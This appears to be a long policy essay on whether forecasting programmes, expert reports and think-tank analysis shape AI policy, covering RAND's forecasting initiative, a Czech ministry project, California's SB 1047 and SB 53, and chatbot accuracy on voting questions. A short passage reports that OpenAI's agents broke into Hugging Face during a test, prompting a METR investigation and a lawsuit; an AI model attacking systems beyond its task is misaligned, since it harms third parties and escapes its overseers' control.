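INFER was meant to give US policymakers forecasts from people outside government, including members of the public. It succeeded Foretell, a project at Georgetown University. The University of Maryland and the software company Cultivate Labs ran INFER from 2022, with seed money from Open Philanthropy. RAND took it over in February 2024 (RAND, 2024) and later renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The founders had hoped to add classified sites for government users, but this was still a goal at the handover.

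RAND (2024) reported that a group of 50 selected forecasters had consistently beaten the rest of the crowd that year. One would expect this of people chosen for their past performance, and the result doesn't show how either group compared with government analysts.

Most of the uses RAND described in December 2024 were still plans. A team studying whether China could make its own advanced chipmaking tools was comparing the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts. One member said the results would "help inform proposed policy actions" as part of a strategy for US leadership in AI. Researchers on African security planned to draw on the forecasts in future commentaries. An unnamed part of the US government had received forecasts about security hotspots and China's AI technology, as part of an effort to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. That could be conceptual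 use, but RAND didn't identify a decision that had changed.

In May 2025, RAND wanted the programme to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND listed it among its current work in March 2026 (*Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026), but it has since closed. RAND keeps a public archive of the programme's 298 scored questions and says that 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts, but gives no reason for the closure. The programme may have closed because it had too little influence, or because a sponsor ran out of money or changed priorities.

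RAND still publishes on the subject. In May 2026, its *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommended adding forecasting to techniques that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning. This may be easier than getting analysts to consult a separate website. Similarly, American cities were much more likely to adopt a tested message when it changed a letter they already sent.

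### The Czech project

Czech Priorities, a non-profit, worked with Metaculus to find out how ordinary ministries could use forecasts. It deliberately avoided foreign policy and intelligence. Its partners included the Czech ministries of education, health, justice and labour, and their questions covered topics such as the demand for teachers and the decline of COVID-19.

The work had scoping, forecasting and implementation phases. During scoping, staff met officials several times to find out what they needed and how they would use an answer. In the forecasting phase, an average of 100 people spent three weeks on two to four questions for each topic. During implementation, staff delivered a written report and met the officials again to plan what to do with it. They sometimes drafted the emails officials used to pass on the results.

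Officials who wanted a forecast because it would be generally useful or would support their argument rarely used it. Others spent a lot of time developing questions and then found they couldn't act on the answers, which risked turning them against forecasting. The questions that mattered most to ministries were often narrow and took a lot of research, and the number of people forecasting each week fell from about 160 to 40 over six months. Some outside experts refused to give probabilities at all. Putting respected experts' names on a report did little to increase the partners' own trust, but it helped them persuade other departments.

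Czech Priorities published these findings in early 2023, while the tournament was still running, so it could not report an overall accuracy score. Its best example of influence seems to predate the three-phase process. Its forecasters quickly estimated how many refugees would reach the Czech Republic after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and staff turned the forecast into two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 people. Widely circulated estimates at the time predicted tens of thousands by the end of the year, but more than 430,000 came. Czech Priorities and another research group used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees, and several ministries used the study to design support for housing, education and employment.

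This is the most convincing case from any of the four programmes, because the forecast was about right, reached ministries in time and informed work they had to do anyway. However, the account comes from the forecasters themselves. The ministries would soon have learned the scale of the problem from the arrivals, so the forecast's value depends on how much earlier it led them to plan, which Czech Priorities doesn't estimate.

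For the next stage, Czech Priorities planned to use public tournaments mainly to find talented forecasters. A standing group of more than 30 of them would then answer ministries' questions quickly.

### Why officials left forecasts unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the American intelligence programmes. Hardly anyone blamed the software.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
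|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible, and analysts had little to gain from using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers couldn't see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about value | 48% | Analysts and their readers didn't know the track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to learn a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted a method they couldn't follow |

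Some analysts had reason to dislike the forecasts. A market gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's, and it leaves a record of who was wrong. Many interviewees thought a powerful sponsor could overcome any resistance, for example by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. When asked directly, 60% also supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared analysts would treat such a rule as a formality.

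The percentages in the table are rough because Samotin and colleagues asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, and inferred many of the obstacles from the remedies people suggested. They found most interviewees through earlier work on forecasting, and all three researchers had published with leaders of the winning team in IARPA's tournament. They also treat doubts about the forecasts' value as a lack of awareness, but given the dispute over how much better the market was, some of the analysts who saw little value in it may have been right.

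One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Whether the difference matters depends on the level of risk at which the government would act, which officials may never have worked out.

The head of the Swift Centre, who led the British Treasury's team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine, thinks forecasters put too much effort into accuracy and the wording of questions. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be asking about, so a precise answer to somebody else's question doesn't help them. Numbers also tend not to reach ministers, because a private office or a senior official clearing the paper is likely to send back a raw percentage as too technical. The Swift Centre's head recalls that some ministers couldn't read a graph properly.

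On this view, the main benefit comes earlier, when officials put numbers on their opinions and discover that they disagree. Suppose two advisers both say that a new AI reporting rule "could" drive companies abroad, but one means 20% and the other means 60%. Once they state those numbers, they can find out whether one of them knows something the other doesn't. The paper that reaches the minister may then be better reasoned, even if it contains no percentages.

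That kind of discussion needs only a few people willing to write down a number, not a platform or a crowd. But it doesn't settle who is right, and a minister deciding whether to introduce the rule would still want to know whether 20% or 60% was closer to the truth. The head of the Swift Centre has an interest in the argument too, because the centre runs workshops in this kind of reasoning and competes for grants with the platforms its head criticises.

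The founder of Cultivate Labs, which built the platform that INFER and RAND used, has worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. The founder says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, especially when acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake, and that none cancelled because of inaccurate forecasts or poor software. Selling to the US government was also expensive, because it required introductions from former senior officials and contracts could take months. The founder now puts forecasts inside a broader analysis, and wants leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change their decision.

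A supplier has an obvious motive to blame its customers, and dissatisfied clients don't always give their real reasons for leaving. The founder has no such motive to admit that so many organisations paid for forecasts and then didn't use them, so that part of the account is easier to believe.

*Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, partly blames the design of the research. IARPA wanted to know how accurate crowds could be, so its tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones more relevant to policy. The memo recommends involving the eventual users in writing the questions, as the Czech project did. It also suggests the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a possible host for a new government programme, but the Initiative is no longer an option.

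### The 2026 dispute over funding

Philanthropists paid for much of the recent work on forecasting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025, by one count. In February 2026, while considering applications for AI forecasting projects, it announced that it was winding down the fund. It warned applicants in an update to its *Request for Proposals* to expect fewer grants than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

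Neither notice explains the decision, so the closure can't be taken as a judgment that forecasting is useless. Forecasting projects may now have to compete directly with other ways of reducing the risks from AI, which would be a stricter test. *Request for Proposals* had already asked for forecasts that would guide action. Its example was a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which may matter a great deal without telling most people what to do differently. But outsiders can't easily judge the fund against its own aims. *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025) observed before the closure that philanthropic grantmakers had not really explained their strategy for forecasting.

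Shortly afterwards, a forecaster who had held first place on the prediction site Manifold for about a year called on the effective altruism movement to stop funding this work. The forecaster estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it, and argued that nobody could point to a forecast that had led to demonstrably better decisions, whereas other grants had produced countable results, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. This argument mostly goes against the forecaster's own interests, since the forecaster had made tens of thousands of dollars on prediction markets and would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

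The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, and that the Institute had advised senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. The chief executive has a stake in the argument, but also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

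The Institute's clearest public example of influencing a decision is a grant programme. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament expected AI systems to achieve top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The results also suggested that progress on those benchmarks would do little to resolve disagreements about AI's effects. The Institute says it was told that these findings played a part in Coefficient Giving's decision to fund better benchmarks, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament. The forecasts underestimated AI progress, but they were accurate enough for this decision because even the slower progress they predicted would soon have made the existing benchmarks uninformative.

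This is a modest return on the money involved. The decision was made by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder rather than a government, which also commissions research from the Institute. Its staff might have reached the same conclusion by watching benchmark scores rise. The chief executive also mentioned that the International AI Safety Report and RAND cite the Institute's work, but citations don't show that the work changed any decisions.

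Forecasting that does influence decisions could still be harmful. One reader objected that the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, and that advice based on such a low figure might have weakened the companies' policies. The chief executive answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tended to agree. That agreement is not reassuring if both groups are making the same mistake.

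The chief executive thinks forecasting research should be compared with think tanks and groups such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. Since governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, even a small improvement could justify the cost. Vivalt, whose forecasting platform has received a little money from the same movement, suggested estimating the benefits from how much spending the forecasts inform. She was confident that organisations with some interest in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year. If, for example, forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more effective, the gain would be $10 million a year, and it would take ten years to recover $100 million. If they made it 5% more effective, it would take two years. Nobody knows the right percentages, and the critic distrusts any argument that multiplies a small guess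 by a very large number.

Some of the clearest examples of forecasting changing decisions, or failing to, involve very small groups. In the online discussion *When has forecasting been useful for you?*, one person reports that a Ukrainian user of Metaculus moved house days before the Russian invasion because of the site's forecast. Another, who claims to have been there at the time, says that Metaculus tried several times to use forecasting for internal decisions and gave up. Both stories are anecdotes, but a person deciding whether to move has far fewer people to convince than an organisation does.

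Outsiders could check the Institute's confidential successes without making them public. The Institute has described them to its funders, but funders who paid for the work would like to believe it succeeded. Vivalt offered to tell an outside observer privately about the cases she knew of, much as Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence. The observer would need to ask officials and company staff what they had originally planned. The observer would also need a list of every project, including those that led to nothing, because an organisation with 50 clients could look successful if judged only by its best two.

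## Case histories of analysis and AI decisions

Governments make their most important decisions about AI only once, so there is usually no comparison group. To judge whether an analysis affected a decision, researchers have to look for evidence within the case: when events happened, whether the law took wording from the analysis, and what reasons the decision-makers have given. Political scientists call this process tracing. This evidence is useful only if it would be unlikely had the analysis made no difference.

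An observer might initially think there is a 50% chance that a report influenced a law. The law came after the report, which was certain if the report influenced it but might have been 60% likely otherwise, so the chance rises only to about 63%. The observer then finds a sentence from the report in the law. If 40% of laws influenced by a report contain a sentence from it, and 2% of other laws do, the chance rises to 97%. But perhaps the law's sponsor needed a governor's signature and copied the sentence to please him. If that made copying 30% likely without the report's influence, the chance is only 69%. The observer therefore has to ask whether lobbying, public alarm or an earlier bill would have produced the same evidence.

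### The veto of SB 1047

California has the best-documented case in AI policy. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, the safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener that set off the argument over evidence-based AI policy. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

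Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted any law to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. That month he asked three academic leaders to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

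Newsom may have had other reasons for the veto. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had fought the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* adds that the bill had unnerved senior California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi.

Newsom's later behaviour also casts doubt on one of his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it also concentrates on the largest developers. He could reasonably accept a crude threshold in a law with lighter duties, because leaving out a dangerous small developer or including a harmless large one then matters less, but the threshold can't have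 been decisive on its own.

### From the working group's report to SB 53

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February 2025 version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, as largely a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. The working group published a draft report in March and the final version on 17 June. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations.

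The timing is consistent with the report having prompted the expansion, but Wiener also had good reason to wait for a US Senate vote, whatever the working group concluded. Around the beginning of July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have largely stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws.

The law's wording is better evidence of the report's influence. Several key principles from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reappear almost word for word in the findings that open the law. One principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The same sentence appears in the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but without third-party evaluations. The drafters evidently worked from the report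 and removed those words.

Findings impose no duties, however, and Wiener had an obvious motive to quote the governor's own experts. A less conspicuous match deserves more weight. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging a legal threshold by how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three points when it recommends changes to the thresholds each year. Few people would notice this clause, so including it would have done little to please the governor. The clause is minor, though, because the legislature can ignore the department's advice.

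The people involved have credited the report too. In a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had incorporated aspects of it. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called it a "roadmap". But Wiener wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and Newsom had commissioned the report, so both would probably have praised it anyway. In Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three leaders say only that the law "moves us towards" their principles. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that she believed the whistleblower protections had been in the bill from the beginning. The report supported that part of the law but can't have been its origin.

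### What the law took and what it left out

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model |
| Outside evaluation | Essential, with legal protection for independent researchers | No compulsory audits and no protection for researchers; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
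| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law, and weigh the cost of including contractors | Protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even a legal one; excludes contractors |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, with a narrow definition at first | Compulsory for developers and voluntary for the public, with a narrow definition |
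| Who is covered | Avoid ordinary measures of company size; don't rely on computing power alone | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Other disclosures | Security, sources of training data, and how people use the models | Security only |

SB 53 matches the advice most closely on safety practices and incident reports. California already had a separate law on training data, which may explain one of the gaps. The difference on company size is harder to explain. Bommasani and colleagues caution against company-size thresholds because a small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek did, and because such thresholds could cover a huge firm in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also requiring a developer to pass the computing threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem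 of small companies with powerful models.

Outside evaluation is the most revealing subject because the experts and the industry took opposite sides. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can't fully understand the risks of their own models, and that society needs assessors with no commercial ties to those developers. In July, the Assembly committee added compulsory audits starting in 2030. It did so despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

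The amendments of 5 September removed the audits. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and notes that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that Wiener had talks with TechNet, a technology trade group. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that the bill now relied more on trust than on verification, a reference to the working group's motto, "trust but verify". Lobbying evidently influenced the decision on audits more than expert advice did.

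Opponents of SB 53 also quoted the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups fairly cited its caution about company size. They also said that its passage on the care needed in disclosing specific vulnerabilities warned against the level of disclosure in the bill. But that passage is about public disclosure, and the provision they opposed required only confidential summaries to a state office. Both sides' use of the report is some evidence of its standing in Sacramento, but not evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

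### Whether California would have passed the law anyway

Much of SB 53, including provisions that match the working group's report, may come from SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. Both bills include whistleblower protections, safety plans and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. MultiState observed that the working group's principles were surprisingly close to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, even though Li, one of the group's leaders, had publicly lobbied against it. That similarity despite Li's opposition is some evidence that the report was independent.

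A second source of SB 53's provisions was existing company practice. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties. A legislator could have copied those commitments into a bill without help from an academic panel.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports, without a governor's report like California's to build on. The comparison is only partial, because the two states' sponsors were in contact. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* reports that Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York bill's sponsor, belong to a private chat in which nine state legislators share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said advice from the group helped persuade him to leave a weakened section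 on audits out of his bill, because other members feared it would become the most that any later law could demand.

California's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in 2024, so it didn't need a report to persuade it in 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. The report may have made signing easier, because he could present the law as the result of the scientific analysis he had asked for. But the 2025 bill was also much milder. Anthropic supported it and had given technical assistance, and none of the other large developers testified against it at the September hearing, though their trade groups did. There is strong evidence that the report shaped parts of the law, but much weaker evidence that Newsom would have vetoed a similar bill without it.

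Public alarm is a less convincing rival explanation. Concern about AI may have helped the bill advance, but it would more likely have led to stricter rules, and legislators spent the final weeks relaxing the bill's requirements.

### AI 2027's readers in government

*AI 2027* is a scenario that put superintelligence only a few years away. Events have so far moved more slowly than it predicted. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. That dilemma is central to the scenario, but people in Washington had worried about it for years, and Vance didn't attribute any policy to what he had read.

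The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 also cites the scenario, in a footnote alongside company leaders' predictions that human-level AI might arrive soon. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, is listed among the bill's registered supporters. The committee's staff therefore knew of the scenario, but the footnote supports only one remark about timing. The case for the bill would have been just as strong without it, because a legislator who expected human-level AI in 2040 could have voted for the same safety plans and incident reports.

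The scenario may have led officials to take rapid AI progress more seriously, though this would be hard to separate from the effect of new models released in the meantime. Its narrative form probably helped, as stories did in the email experiment with state legislators.

### METR's investigation as evidence for regulators

METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face could have had a more direct use, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. METR published it in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

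Events again happened in the order one would expect if the analysis had mattered, but it isn't clear that the state relied on METR, or that any regulator has. OpenAI had itself acknowledged the break-in, so the state had grounds to investigate without METR's analysis. METR's account of what the agents did could help a court understand the attack. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends more on what OpenAI knew beforehand, and the state can demand the company's documents to find out.

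A citation in the court papers would show that the state's lawyers knew of METR's work, but not that it led to the lawsuit. An independent investigation could also matter later, for example if a judge preferred METR's account to OpenAI's.

### Who supplies institutional analysis

The California report contains a good deal of institutional analysis, the study of how a policy would work in practice. For incident reporting, an analyst would ask which events count, who has to report them, who reads the reports, and why a company might not report. Bommasani and colleagues found that people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when reporting is compulsory. They also cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years. And they describe an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it covered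 them, and many concluded it didn't. Even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't have revealed these problems.

Some parliaments have their own analysis offices. The best known was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised it, and its staff consulted outside experts and set out options without recommending one. It produced about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the legislature's own budget. Critics said its studies often took too long to affect a vote. Some Republicans also thought it favoured the Democrats and resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme.

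The Office's influence is clearest in the case of lie detectors. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific evidence for using polygraphs to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, so the report was not the only cause. But it addressed the central question in the dispute, whether the machines worked, and legislators on both sides had reason to trust a body they jointly controlled.

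Several organisations took over parts of the job. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies write longer studies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has carried out technology assessments since 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. That year a study for Congress recommended strengthening these bodies instead of reviving the old office. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, works more quickly and is best known for briefings of about four pages. The influence of such briefings is difficult to trace because, for example, if a member of parliament reads one and decides not to propose a bad amendment, there is no amendment to study.

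### When departments don't know what to ask

Analysts can do little for officials who haven't worked out what they need. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026), a report for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, draws on interviews with more than 30 current and former senior officials, academics and people who work between them. It found that government departments had too often been unclear about what they wanted from researchers. Universities have greatly expanded their efforts to reach officials. A 2022 count found at least 46 university bodies for this purpose, many with overlapping services, so an official with little time may not know which to approach.

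McAlary and colleagues want each department to write down what it needs from researchers, put a named leader in charge, and give staff time to maintain contacts. These changes are sensible, but interviews can't show how often they would alter a decision. The Institute has also spent more than a decade helping academics work with government, so it was likely to favour more of that work.

The California report avoided the problem because Governor Newsom, who would have to sign or veto the next bill, had asked for it. The Czech ministries, by contrast, rarely used forecasts they had wanted only for general interest. But the customer's question also limits what a report covers. Bommasani and colleagues left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres because they understood Newsom to be asking about the most advanced models.

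### Who pays for the analysis

Much of the money for think tanks' work on AI comes from technology companies or from philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risks. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service's programme to pay for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics said the money was shifting attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative disasters. They also said strict licensing would suit the leading AI companies, which could afford to comply.

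Horizon replied that it didn't select people for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices, and RAND defended the independence of its research. Supporters of the philanthropists can also argue that few others would pay for this work, since companies don't make money from studying how their products might cause a disaster. These are reasonable answers to the charge that funders dictate conclusions, but they don't address a subtler kind of bias.

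Suppose that 100 analysts are evenly divided over whether governments should license AI models. A foundation pays ten of the supporters to work on the question full-time, and each of them writes five reports a year while the other 90 analysts write one each. Supporters then produce 90 reports and opponents 50. A legislator who counted the reports would think that almost two-thirds of experts supported licensing, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

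Industry money can have the same effect, and it brings a more obvious conflict of interest. The think tank New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. In 2017 it parted with a research team whose leader had praised a European fine on Google. New America denied that Google had caused the decision. Whether or not the denial was true, researchers elsewhere who depended on such a donor could easily have concluded that criticism was risky.

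The companies' best defence is that they know the most about their own systems. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, so they recommend using industry expertise and checking it independently. Companies also sometimes support regulation. Anthropic argued in a letter supporting SB 53 that, without legal duties, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A sceptic could answer that the law makes Anthropic's rivals do what it already did voluntarily. Both could be true, and Anthropic's motive doesn't determine whether the law is good.

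Disclosing funding helps readers look for bias but doesn't measure it. Giving the same question to two separate teams, which would also suit the international expert reviews, can test for bias if the teams have different funders. Agreement between a group that AI companies support and one that safety philanthropists support is stronger evidence than many reports from either side alone. Readers can also look for conclusions that a funder or author wouldn't have wanted, as when a report led by an opponent of SB 1047 endorsed many of the bill's ideas.

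Public funding frees analysts from relying on donors but makes them dependent on politicians. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost a little over $20 million a year by the time it closed, or perhaps $45 million in today's money. Opponents of California's law later set up Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Congress could easily afford such an office again, but a majority that disliked its findings could close it, as an earlier majority closed the OTA.

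## Studies of what informs the public about AI

The legislators who pass AI laws answer to voters, most of whom will never read an expert review. Voters learn about AI from news, friends and social media, and some now ask AI about public affairs.

### Where people look

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Fewer wanted AI's help with how to vote (12%) or whom to vote for (10%). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of registered voters surveyed that May were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. News articles (68%), friends, family or colleagues (62%) and social media (53%) were far more popular.

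Another survey gives a much higher number. The National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, according to *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). Election information is a broader category than candidates and ballot issues, and people may also differ over what counts as using AI. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) says that only about 10% of Americans report getting news from chatbots, but 60% report reading the AI summaries that appear with search results. Someone who searches for a polling place and reads the summary has used AI, but may not say so in a survey.

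Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, the user asked whom or what to vote for. This is compatible with the 10% in the poll, because the poll counted people, not conversations. Someone who asks for voting advice in one of 300 conversations a year counts fully in the poll, but that request is about 0.3% of their conversations.

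*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes, 82.6% of whom expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs. Far fewer expected mass unemployment or artificial general intelligence.

### Telling people what is coming

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether a forecast changes such views. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

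The nearer dates did not generally cause more concern. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecasts, concern about unemployment rose modestly, but support for the policies did not change. UC Merced's summary of the study, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, whereas the paper's abstract reports that they generally did not.

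The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the researchers would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about eight percentage points. It is also not obvious that people should have reacted more. Someone who already favours retraining has no reason to change their mind because the date moves from 2060 to 2030. People who did not react to the 2026 date have a good case, since economists who studied the American job market that year found no widespread displacement.

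Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK to test whether forecasts of AI disaster draw attention away from problems AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. The University of Zurich reports that participants remained just as alert to these problems after reading apocalyptic warnings. This is evidence against a common objection to talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that such talk persuades anyone to act.

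There is some evidence that messages about existential risk persuade people less than other messages about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI messages on 1,063 people. Those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. These results would help a campaigner choose a message, but they wouldn't help a voter work out which risks are largest, because a message about a smaller danger can still rouse people.

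A longer presentation had a much larger effect on a very different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, with larger shifts among people who had known less about the subject. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the study had no comparison group, and attendees may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The audience was also plainly unusual. Its members had chosen to attend, and their initial median estimate of 50% was far above the 0.38% that the median superforecaster gave for human extinction from AI by 2100 in the 2022 tournament, although the two questions differed.

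Neither the Harvard study nor Menon and Zhang's can show how long an effect lasts, because nobody questioned the participants again weeks later. For a campaign about a vote six months away, the duration would matter more than the size of the first reaction.

### Chatbots as election guides

Voting rules are a good test of chatbots as a source of public information, because the right answers are published and a wrong one can make someone lose their vote. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes how Gardner's non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline.

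Error rates varied widely around this average. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product answered equally many questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. A voter's chance of getting a wrong or outdated answer therefore depended heavily on which chatbot they used, and few voters would have known which one to choose.

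NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported the companies' replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. The non-profit answered that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. Anthropic's point is reasonable in principle. Putting the same few hundred questions to both versions on the same day and publishing all the answers would settle it.

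De la Fuente and her co-authors at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, acknowledge the same limitation in their test. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's Muse Spark, which they had to question by hand. In English, 12% of answers were wrong or outdated, close to the 13.9% in the October test. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline.

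| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% |
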